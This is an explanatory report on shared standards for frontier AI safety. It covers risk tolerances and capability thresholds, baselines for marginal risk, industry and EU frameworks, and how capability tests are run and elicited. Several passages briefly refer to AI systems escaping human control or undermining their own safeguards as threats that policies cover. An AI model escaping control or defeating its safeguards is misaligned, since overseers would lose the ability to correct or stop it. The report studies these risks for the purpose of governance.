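# Shared standards for evidence and safeguards against catastrophic AI risk

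## What a shared standard would settle

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. In 2026 these are the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few rivals. Catastrophic risk is the risk that such a model contributes to very large harm, such as mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage.

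Most of the discussion concerns three threats. A model could enable someone without the usual expertise to build a biological or chemical weapon. A model could also find and exploit weaknesses in software, making large attacks on critical systems much easier. Finally, people could lose the ability to direct, correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes.

Each developer currently decides for itself what evidence would show that a model poses one of these threats, and what protection would then be enough. In November 2026, the journalist Sweta Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still happens inside the companies, each with its own evaluation framework. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's model Astra had reached the "Critical"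 level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems and without a human directing each step. OpenAI both defined the level and judged that Astra met it. That judgement may well be right, but a rival with an equally able model could have set the threshold elsewhere and announced nothing.

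A standard is a documented, agreed rule for defining, measuring or doing something. It may be voluntary, or a law or contract may make it binding.

### Four kinds of standard

Standards serve different purposes, and arguments about AI safety often confuse them. The AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* sorts standards by purpose, with examples from older industries.

A definition gives everyone the same term or unit. For example, every manufacturer's A4 paper has sides in the ratio of the square root of two to one. A measurement method is a repeatable procedure for finding something out, such as the steps a laboratory follows to check a medical device's readings. A performance requirement is the result a product has to reach, such as how accurate that device must be to count as safe for patients. A management process concerns the organisation and its routines, such as the practices that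 keep a food factory's output safe to eat.

The Hub puts test methods and performance requirements under one heading. For frontier AI, it is better to separate them, because two developers can agree on a limit and still disagree about how to test whether a model has exceeded it.

Whether evidence is good is a question about measurement methods. A shared method would fix, for example, how many attempts a model gets at a task and which tools it may use. A safeguard is any technical measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from a model, and whether it is strong enough is a question about performance requirements. The answer still depends on a measurement method, though. A rule that a safeguard must block 99 of every 100 dangerous requests means little until somebody has defined "dangerous" and settled who writes the requests and how hard they try to get round the safeguard.

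Management processes settle neither question. They determine who must see the results and when, and who may stop a release. A company could follow an excellent process and still rely on worthless test scores.

In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five developers' policies with existing international risk management standards, chiefly those of ISO, the international standards organisation. They credit the ISO standards with a mature vocabulary and decades of use in high-stakes industries, but find them abstract and note that the drafters did not have frontier AI in mind. Pace is also a problem, because ISO reviews its standards every five years, whereas Anthropic took its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from version 1.0 to version 3.4 in under three, according to the policy's change log.

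### How developers came to write their own rules

Anthropic's policy is an example of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it finds, tests for and reduces catastrophic risk. Its first version dates from 19 September 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, came up with the idea. A week after Anthropic's first version, METR published a general description of the idea under the name "responsible scaling policies".

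Anthropic used an if-then rule. It described levels of capability in advance and specified the safeguards each would need. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Such a level is usually called a capability threshold, and reaching it means the developer must assess the model further or protect it better.

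The British government also encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023, and it issued a guide to what good policies might contain, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One passage comes close to stating the purpose of a shared standard. It says developers should tie their thresholds to observations so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. The guide also concedes that no fixed set of tests is likely to detect every risk reliably, because the science is so young, and it leaves the choice of practices to the companies.

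OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and plans to revise it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework, bringing the number of detailed policies to three by the time governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, as METR noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

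The practice spread in Seoul, where sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu, signed the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no measure could keep its risk below the threshold.

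How strict that last promise is depends entirely on where the threshold sits, and the signatories kept that decision for themselves. They could define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place, the setting of use or some other factor. The Seoul summit therefore made thresholds normal but let them vary between signatories. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

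Four more companies signed later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that had published frameworks by December 2025 and six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, that had not. IBM and Samsung had published a different kind of document.

### Where the frameworks agree and where they part

The latest edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) covers all twelve frameworks and remains the broadest side-by-side comparison of the texts. It is slightly out of date because it covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic substantially rewrote in February 2026.

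METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks. All twelve include safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the files of learned numbers that someone would need to steal to run the model. Capability thresholds, a timetable for tests and conditions for holding back a release each appear in nine frameworks, and conditions for halting development appear in eight. The rarest element, addressed in seven, is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test.

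Of these elements, elicitation also bears most directly on whether a test result is good evidence, because a dangerous model can look harmless if testers make little effort to draw out its capabilities. Between METR's March and December 2025 editions, the counts for accountability, deployment safeguards and both kinds of halt rose, while the count for elicitation stayed at seven.

These are counts of presence. They tell a reader that a framework has a threshold, and nothing about whether it resembles anyone else's. METR itself stresses that each policy is distinct, and its excerpts on chemical and biological weapons show by how much. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

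| Developer and its name for the level | What triggers it | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift level 1" | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | A baseline without generative AI |
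| Amazon, "Critical Capability Threshold" | The model enables a non-expert to produce and deploy a CBRN weapon reliably | Other public research or tools, such as internet search |
| Microsoft, "High" | The model gives meaningful help to someone with a science education making a known weapon, or to a PhD-level expert making a new one | Nothing specific in the wording of the level |
| xAI, acceptance criterion for deployment | The model answers 1 in 20 or more of the restricted questions in an internal set on biology and chemistry | No comparison; the criterion is a rate of answers |

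Companies define the same terms differently. Amazon calls a model's capability "critical" when it can enable a non-expert to build a working weapon. OpenAI would classify much the same ability as "High" and reserves "Critical" for graver cases, such as a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The label affects when OpenAI requires safeguards, which is before release at "High" and already during development at "Critical".

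The triggers differ too. Most of the levels in the table concern uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with a model's help than with other resources, but the companies compare against different resources. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021. Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 in the text that METR quoted in March 2025. Amazon gives no date, so its baseline presumably shifts as public tools improve.

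METR counts xAI among the nine developers with capability thresholds, but xAI's criterion measures how often the model answers, which depends on its training to refuse as well as on what it knows. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens would pass if it reliably refused to share it. Checking this may be sensible when deciding whether to release a model, but it cannot replace a test of ability. xAI's figure is therefore not comparable with OpenAI's threshold, which concerns what a model is able to do.

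The frameworks differ even on whether they cover loss of control. Google DeepMind lists misalignment among its threats, and xAI and Naver list loss of control by name. Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. OpenAI sets thresholds for AI self-improvement, but it treats a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards as a research topic and has not yet set a threshold for it.

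Ziosi and colleagues describe a deeper problem that harmonised wording would not fix. Developers often do not explain what they mean by risk, why they set a threshold where they did, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Without those explanations, an outsider cannot tell whether two thresholds represent the same level of risk, however similar or different their wording. Later sections assess attempts to grade the frameworks, as well as laws that refer to them, but neither can supply the missing reasoning.

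### One capability, two verdicts

Suppose two developers have built equally capable models. Each runs a trial in which people with basic laboratory training work on a demanding biological task, a harmless stand-in for a step in making a weapon. In both trials, 40% of participants succeed with the model's help. Both developers consider an uplift of 10 percentage points or more meaningful and require strong safeguards when a model reaches it.

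The first developer gives its comparison group the tools available in 2021, and 20 in 100 succeed. The uplift is 20 points, so the model has crossed the threshold. The second gives its comparison group everything publicly available today, including older AI models, and 35 in 100 succeed. The uplift is 5 points, so the developer releases the model with ordinary protections.

Neither company has misreported anything, and each comparison has some merit. Comparing a model with the tools of 2021 measures how much help AI has added altogether, while comparing it with today's tools measures what this one release adds. But the public is now exposed to a model that one careful company would consider dangerous, released with the safeguards of a company that does not. Anyone who wants to misuse such a model will pick the one with weaker safeguards, so the first company's months of work on protections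 have improved safety much less than they should have, and the company may have lost customers as a result. A regulator who read the two published verdicts would wrongly conclude that the models differ.

A shared method would remove this disagreement, but it would not make the answer correct. If the common comparison is bad, every developer errs in the same direction, which is the best argument against standardising early. Microsoft makes a related argument for its qualitative thresholds, which it says allow flexibility while understanding of frontier AI risk is still developing. This worry is a good reason to write standards that people can revise quickly. It is a weaker reason to keep the measures private, because then nobody can tell whether developers disagree about the models or about how to measure them.

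The largest developers have started to act as if they agree. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, six companies committed in a White House accord to meet regularly to establish standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

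Whoever writes the rules will need more than a common test. A decision to release a model rests on a chain of seven links, and a standard could fail at any of them:

1. A risk limit, which states how much risk of catastrophe is low enough to proceed.
2. Evidence of capability, from tests that bring out what the model can really do.
3. Evidence of harm, which connects a test score to what people could do with the model, or the model could do by itself, outside the test.
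4. Safeguards strong enough to bring that harm back under the limit, including security against theft and measures that keep a model under test from getting out.
5. An argument that joins the limit, the evidence and the safeguards into a case that the system is safe enough, and that exposes the assumptions on which the case depends.
6. A check by people who did not build the model and who have enough access to find mistakes.
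7. A rule with force, so that a developer who skips a link, or fails at one, faces some consequence.

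## How much risk is acceptable: thresholds and tolerances

The risk limit comes first in that chain because it determines how much evidence the other links have to supply. Suppose testers try 300 times to get dangerous help from a protected model and fail every time. If the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers would try, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 such attempts would succeed. That is enough for a limit of 1 in 100, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 attempts without a success.

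A risk tolerance is the level of risk, in words or numbers, that a developer or regulator accepts as low enough to proceed. Every developer has one, written down or not, because releasing a model always means accepting some risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, imagine a company that releases a model and accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon by following the model's instructions. They found no company that appeared to have a clear limit of this kind. Little had changed by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' published policies, and no developer reached 25% for defining its tolerance in terms that outsiders can verify.

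### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most limits that developers have published are capability thresholds. A risk threshold instead sets the maximum acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

Capability thresholds are popular because developers can test for them. Risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm, whether they can access the model and how well society defends itself, none of which a laboratory can measure. A capability test is far from perfect, but its results are much less uncertain than a risk estimate, and a company can act on them quickly.

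However, a capability threshold is only a proxy for risk, and it doesn't establish that the risk just below it is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies setting these thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to catastrophe, and paid less attention to how likely that was. The thresholds may therefore be too strict, if attackers are rare or defences are good. They may also be too lax, without the company having any way to notice. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when they are not tied to a concrete accident or attack.

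Risk thresholds directly address harm, which is what the public cares about. They can also use the same unit for different threats, such as expected deaths, so that a company does not accidentally tolerate ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. A company that commits to a number before it sees its results will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Because a risk threshold leaves the choice of safeguards open, a law that used one would not lock in the methods of 2026.

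Risk thresholds are hard to apply because risk is hard to estimate. There is little data from past incidents, researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know their models, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. A company close to its limit also has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes a low estimate easier to justify.

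Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which maps the routes from a capability to harm, and uses it to find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. Reaching that level triggers safeguards, which must be strong enough to bring the estimated risk back within the limit. American nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to judge whether power plants need new general requirements.

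They also want risk thresholds to inform decisions without dictating them until risk estimates improve. In their view, a company might keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, because it distrusts the estimates or because the capability brings large benefits. This is a sensible allowance for bad data, but it is also a large loophole. A shared standard that adopted it would at least need to require the company to put its reasons in writing.

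*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI risk, defines risk as the expected harm over a set period, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. By that measure, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people equals one certain death. Regulators in other industries seldom reduce risk to a single number like this. They more often set a maximum probability for each of several levels of severity, allowing only very small probabilities for very large death tolls. That approach suits catastrophic AI risk better because the concern is entirely with the most severe outcomes.

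### How nuclear power and aviation state their limits

Koessler and colleagues collected examples from industries that already use numerical risk thresholds. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's 1988 guidance, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (2020) treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

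Many industries with two such lines apply a rule called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") to risks that fall between them. The operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this approach, a developer could not release a frontier model whose risk was above the upper line, however expensive the remedy. If the risk was between the two lines, the developer would have to keep adding safeguards up to the point of gross disproportion. Critics call ALARP vague and say that it can stifle innovation.

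Each figure depends on decisions about what to count. Aviation limits apply per flight-hour and nuclear limits per year. American nuclear rules apply one limit to individuals within a mile of the plant and another to the population within 50 miles. American rocket-launch rules once capped the risks from debris, toxic release and blast separately, at 30 in a million each, but later set a single cap of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI limit also needs to specify a period, an area and the hazards it covers. A period of twelve months would fit a company's planning cycle but could miss the harm from a biological weapon that took several years to develop. The area is simpler to choose, because people use the models everywhere and the harm could occur anywhere, so the limit would have to cover the whole world.

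These numbers are choices rather than scientific discoveries. Some regulators based them on the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving. A few, mainly in shipping, weighed costs against benefits, and most seem to have copied another industry or country. The acceptable probability of an event that kills 1,000 people was 1 in a million a year under British limits on transporting dangerous substances. Under the Swiss environment office's limits for fixed installations and tunnels, it was 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Stating a number does not make regulators agree, but it lets anyone see the disagreement and ask what justifies it, which would be impossible if both policies promised only "low" risk.

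### The Frontier Model Forum's two steps

AI developers also have a shared scheme, but without numerical thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds that work in sequence.

An enabling capability threshold is the same as an ordinary capability threshold. Meta's example is PhD-level proficiency in biology. A model that crosses this threshold is not necessarily too dangerous to release. An acceptable training or deployment threshold then determines whether the developer may release the model, or train it further, with added safeguards. This depends on the capability results, the expected strength of the safeguards and society's ability to withstand an attack.

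The sequence makes sense because it spares developers from applying heavy safeguards to weak models and gives them a reason to prepare before a strong one arrives. But the release decision should depend on a stated risk tolerance, and the companies mostly use vague wording instead. OpenAI considers whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon considers whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Two companies could apply these tests honestly and accept very different chances of catastrophe.

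### The consensus threshold for biology

The closest thing to a shared capability threshold is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). The threshold is whether a model can significantly help people with little scientific training to get, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources available to them. The Forum presents this as an emerging consensus, and all six companies' frameworks include slight variations on it. Most of the remaining disagreement is over what the individual phrases mean.

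The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the word "significantly" in the threshold is ambiguous and that developers must use their own judgement. Suppose a model raises the success rate on a laboratory task from 1% to 3%. The rate has tripled but risen by only two percentage points, and either figure could be the relevant one. The Forum's explanation also mentions reductions in the expertise, resources or time an attacker needs. A model might save months of work without raising the final success rate, and the threshold doesn't specify how to weigh one kind of help against the other.

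The May 2025 frameworks described a **"non-expert"** differently. OpenAI's "novice" had a basic technical background. Microsoft, which had a separate level for low-skilled people, might have called the same person *medium-skilled*. Anthropic assumed a basic STEM background, funding and up to a year of free time. These choices determine whom a developer recruits for a trial and how long it lasts. A model might give enough help to a biology graduate with a year to spare but be useless to someone with no scientific background and only a weekend.

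The Forum's threshold uses the wording "obtain, produce, or deploy", so significant help at any one of these stages is enough to meet it. Amazon's wording has "and" instead of "or", so a model that gave significant help only with production would meet the Forum's threshold but not Amazon's.

The phrase **"other available resources"** ("baseline resources" elsewhere in the document) does not specify a date or whether other AI models count as resources. The worked example in the previous section showed that this choice alone can reverse a verdict. The Forum treats it as an open question.

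The Forum says companies should use its threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards, because good information may not give anyone access to a laboratory or the materials. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable once a model reaches the threshold.

### What the EU Code requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it must write a safety framework that describes and justifies its "systemic risk acceptance criteria", including a set of risk tiers. Validaitor, an AI compliance company, summarises Measure 4.1, which governs these criteria, as calling for measurable tiers.

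For each tier, the framework must outline the safeguards the company would need once a model reaches it. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and disclose whether outside bodies, such as governments, influence its decisions to proceed. Before putting a model on the market, the company identifies the risks, analyses them and compares them with its criteria. If the risks are unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps.

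The Code goes further than the Forum's scheme because it requires each company to justify its criteria and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework. This should let the office see and compare companies' tolerances. But each company still writes its own criteria, so two companies may justify different limits and both comply.

### Fixed baselines and the ratchet

A limit on added risk also needs a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a static historical standard, such as the risk in 2023, from a marginal assessment, which counts only the risk a model adds to everything already available. These terms overlap, because an increase since 2023 is also a difference from a baseline. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) draw a clearer distinction between a pre-AI baseline, which excludes modern AI systems,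 and a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used.

If the baseline moves with the industry, risk can build up in small steps. Suppose a rule permits each new model to increase risk by up to 15% over the present level. Five successive models that each add 10% to the risk left by the one before would all comply, but together they would raise risk by about 61%.

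| Model | Increase over the previous level | Total risk (start = 100) | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 110 | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 121 | 21% |
| 3 | 10% | 133 | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 146 | 46% |
| 5 | 10% | 161 | 61% |

Suppose a developer allows each new model to raise risk by up to 15% over the previous one, and each model raises it by 10%. Five models in a row would pass, but total risk would rise by 61%, because 1.1 to the fifth power is 1.61. After eight models, risk would have more than doubled. If the 15% limit applied to the total increase since the start, the second model would fail. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth when developers use existing models as the baseline.

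Koessler and colleagues advise stating increases in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. This would slow the build-up of risk from one model to the next but not stop it. If each model could add up to 10 points to an original risk of 100, five models could add 50.

The example assumes that the existing risk stays constant. If defenders cut the total by a tenth between releases, through better vaccines or faster software repairs, it would hold roughly steady, because 1.1 times 0.9 is 0.99. So a marginal rule allows total risk to ratchet up, but whether it does depends on how fast defences improve. Finding out requires measuring the total, and a rule that covers only the latest addition gives nobody a reason to do that.

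A fixed baseline becomes outdated as the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so evaluators who compare a model with 2023 will eventually blame it for help that anyone could find elsewhere. The Forum also worries that a company holding to an old standard would fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and could not keep this up without industry-wide standards. That is a fair objection to one company adopting a fixed baseline alone, but it is much weaker against a shared standard, which would bind the rivals too.

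### Testing the defence of marginal risk

The defence starts from the sound point that a decision about a release can change only the risk that release adds. If a criminal can already get the same help from a search engine, withholding the model protects nobody. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this to models whose weights anyone can download, and concludes that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap, accessible capabilities. Added risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Researchers can compare people who have a model with people who do not, but they cannot directly observe the yearly probability of an AI-assisted pandemic.

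The argument is more doubtful when the baseline is a competitor's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six developers' frameworks referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

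For misuse, the reasoning holds only if attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. The company also has to assess its rival's model and safeguards from outside, and the rival may keep the details secret. Developers find it hard to assess even their own models. In 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

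Judging a model by the risk it adds to a baseline works worst for loss of control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models and then what they add, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline. The risk from a rival's model can't serve as the baseline either, because if each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing both nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

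When every developer is reckless, each one's marginal risk can look small because the total risk is already so high. A commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. Together they have a 99.2% chance of causing at least one. Removing any one developer lowers the figure only to 96%, so each can claim a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points. Meta's 2025 framework has a similar problem. A model meets its "critical" threshold only if the catastrophe would not occur without that model, so if two equally capable models are available, neither meets the threshold.

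Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause disease. Each mine's owner could argue that its own negligence made no difference. Courts in some countries would hold all the owners liable anyway.

Marginal risk is therefore useful for measuring what a model contributes but poorly suited to setting the limit. A standard could require developers to report both how much a model adds to today's risk and how much risk has risen since a fixed year, and apply the limit to the second figure. Alaga and Chen similarly want developers to state their baseline and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. When several developers exceed the limit together, it is hard to decide who must cut back, since each can blame the others.

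### The objection from false precision

Aviation can use a figure like one in a billion because it has long records of flights and failures. Nobody has such records for AI-assisted pandemics or for AI systems escaping control, so a number may make a guess look like a measurement. The Frontier Model Forum notes that existing numbers for AI often come from experts' estimates. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue more broadly in *Leashes, not guardrails* that fixed barriers are unrealistic for AI. They favour management-based regulation, which focuses on how firms manage their risks.

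This is a serious objection to letting a risk estimate alone decide a release, but a less convincing one to stating a limit. Even a company with an excellent process must eventually stop adding safeguards and release the model, and it then accepts some level of risk. Calling that level "low" or "appropriate" hides how much risk the company has accepted. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, argues that defining an unacceptable level forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. Koessler and colleagues agree that the choice involves hard questions, such as how to value a life or how cautious to be under uncertainty, but point out that companies already answer them implicitly whenever they release a model.

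A risk limit can be exact even when estimates of the risk are uncertain. A regulator can set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year while experts put the risk somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The standard then needs a rule for ranges that straddle the limit. For example, it could require the developer to add safeguards or gather better evidence until the whole range falls below the limit. Uncertainty does restrict which limits are useful. An AI limit of one in a billion would be pointless today, because no available evidence could show that a model met it.

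## What makes a capability test good evidence

Most evidence about what a frontier model can do comes from capability tests, in which testers give the model a set of tasks and count how many it completes. The score is good evidence only if a less able model would have scored lower and a more able one higher. But a weak model can score well because it saw the answers in training, and a capable one can score badly because the testers cut it off before it finished.

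Two documents come closest to a shared method for avoiding such mistakes. The first is AI 800-2, a draft guide that NIST, the US standards institute, released on 30 January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as voluntary and preliminary. They cover automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software can mark. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) counts nine practices in the draft, from the choice of objectives to the wording of the final claim. The second document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science for evaluators who test other people's models. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed it in July 2026. It builds on NIST's draft, so the two mostly agree, but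 it gives more detail on elicitation.

Appendix 3 of the safety chapter in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to show that their model evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it correctly describes what the model did under the test's conditions and does not come from a bug or a faulty answer key. It is externally valid if it also holds outside the test. It is reproducible if another team with the same model, tasks and settings would get a similar score.

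Suppose a developer gives a model 200 multiple-choice questions about virology, with a correct answer key and published settings. The result would probably be internally valid and reproducible, but it might reveal little about whether the model could help an amateur work out why an experiment had failed. Reproducibility is the easiest of the three criteria to check. It is also the least reassuring by itself, because a second team that repeats the first team's mistake will get the same wrong result.

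### Stating the claim and defining what to measure

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's first practice is to define the objective by recording how the results will be used and which underlying capability is being assessed. The Network says evaluators should do this before they develop or run the test. They should give a precise working definition of the capability, list what it excludes and measure its component skills separately. The Network also describes preregistration as best practice, with evaluators writing the experiments and a draft report and having them approved before starting work on the model. Like setting a risk limit in advance, this makes it harder to change the criteria later.

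How a capability test should be run depends on the claim it is meant to support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about what a system can do at its best from claims that one system outperforms another. Testing a system at its best requires the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably build. When systems are compared, they all need the same tasks, scoring and budget, even if that set-up suits some of them badly.

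For catastrophic risk, the most important thing for a developer to show is usually that its model *cannot* do something, such as break into a well-defended company network, even with the tools and money available to a serious criminal group. A ranking doesn't establish this, because it only shows how models compare with each other, and even the lowest-ranked model may be dangerous.

The test also needs construct validity, which means that it measures what it is said to measure. NIST lists this among the open questions of AI measurement, because claims about a capability often do not match what the benchmark measures. For example, a quiz on computer security is not a valid test of "hacking ability", because naming a flaw does not require finding one in unfamiliar software, writing code that exploits it or recovering when the first attempt fails.

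### Choosing the tasks

In its draft, NIST asks evaluators to document what each benchmark measures and whether it measures the target capability directly or only by proxy. Automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, according to Smith, but much of what matters in a real attack has none of these properties.

The Network also warns that automating marking pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can mark, which may not be the ability they care about. It tells them to inspect test items by hand where possible, and to check that the tasks are neither too easy nor too hard to distinguish between models. They should also consider how many items they need and how varied those items are. If a benchmark only has proxy tasks, evaluators should use threat models and experts' knowledge to support the connection between those tasks and the real capability.

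Contamination is a further risk. If the tasks or their answers were in a model's training data, a good score may only show that the model remembered them. The Network recommends keeping questions or answers private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* suggests that testers publish some items, so that outside experts can judge their quality, and hide the rest. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports that NIST launched a programme in July 2026 to test models on data their developers have never seen. The programme starts with models that process images and text, so it does not yet offer a blind test for the most dangerous capabilities.

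Flawed tasks can remain in a widely used benchmark for years. SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix bugs in real software by running automated tests on each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

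The audited problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark, which implies about 500 problems in total, at least 82 of them faulty, or roughly one in six. The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the whole set because OpenAI deliberately examined the suspicious part. Faulty tests lower the score of a model that solves problems properly, while contamination raises the score of one that has memorized the expected answers. A reader can't tell from the final percentage how much each effect contributed.

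### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation affects the result more than most readers of a test report would guess. A modern model works through a harness, which is software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry failed steps. The same model may complete a long task in one harness but never in another.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like environments that people can solve completely. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% on a second harness with features that OpenAI had designed for managing its context, the material it has available as it works.

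The lower score is better for comparing Astra with a rival on equal terms, and the higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do with good support. A developer trying to show that its model falls below a capability threshold should have to test the model with good support. If the threshold had been 80%, testing with the standard harness alone would have wrongly placed Astra below it.

A model's score also depends on its budget, meaning how many tokens (chunks of text) it can process during the test. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. When performance is still rising, OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the score as performance under a particular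 harness and budget, and state that it is only a lower bound on the model's capability. This is sound advice that a standard could make compulsory.

The Network partly resolves the conflict between comparing models fairly and getting the best performance from each by separating how a model produces its answers from how testers mark them. Testers should always mark every model's answers the same way. They may vary prompts and other settings when they want to find out what each model can do, because they learn little about a model's ability from a prompt that works badly for it. A threshold standard could therefore require one run on a common harness, so that outsiders can compare models, and another on the best harness the evaluators can build, to inform the safety decision.

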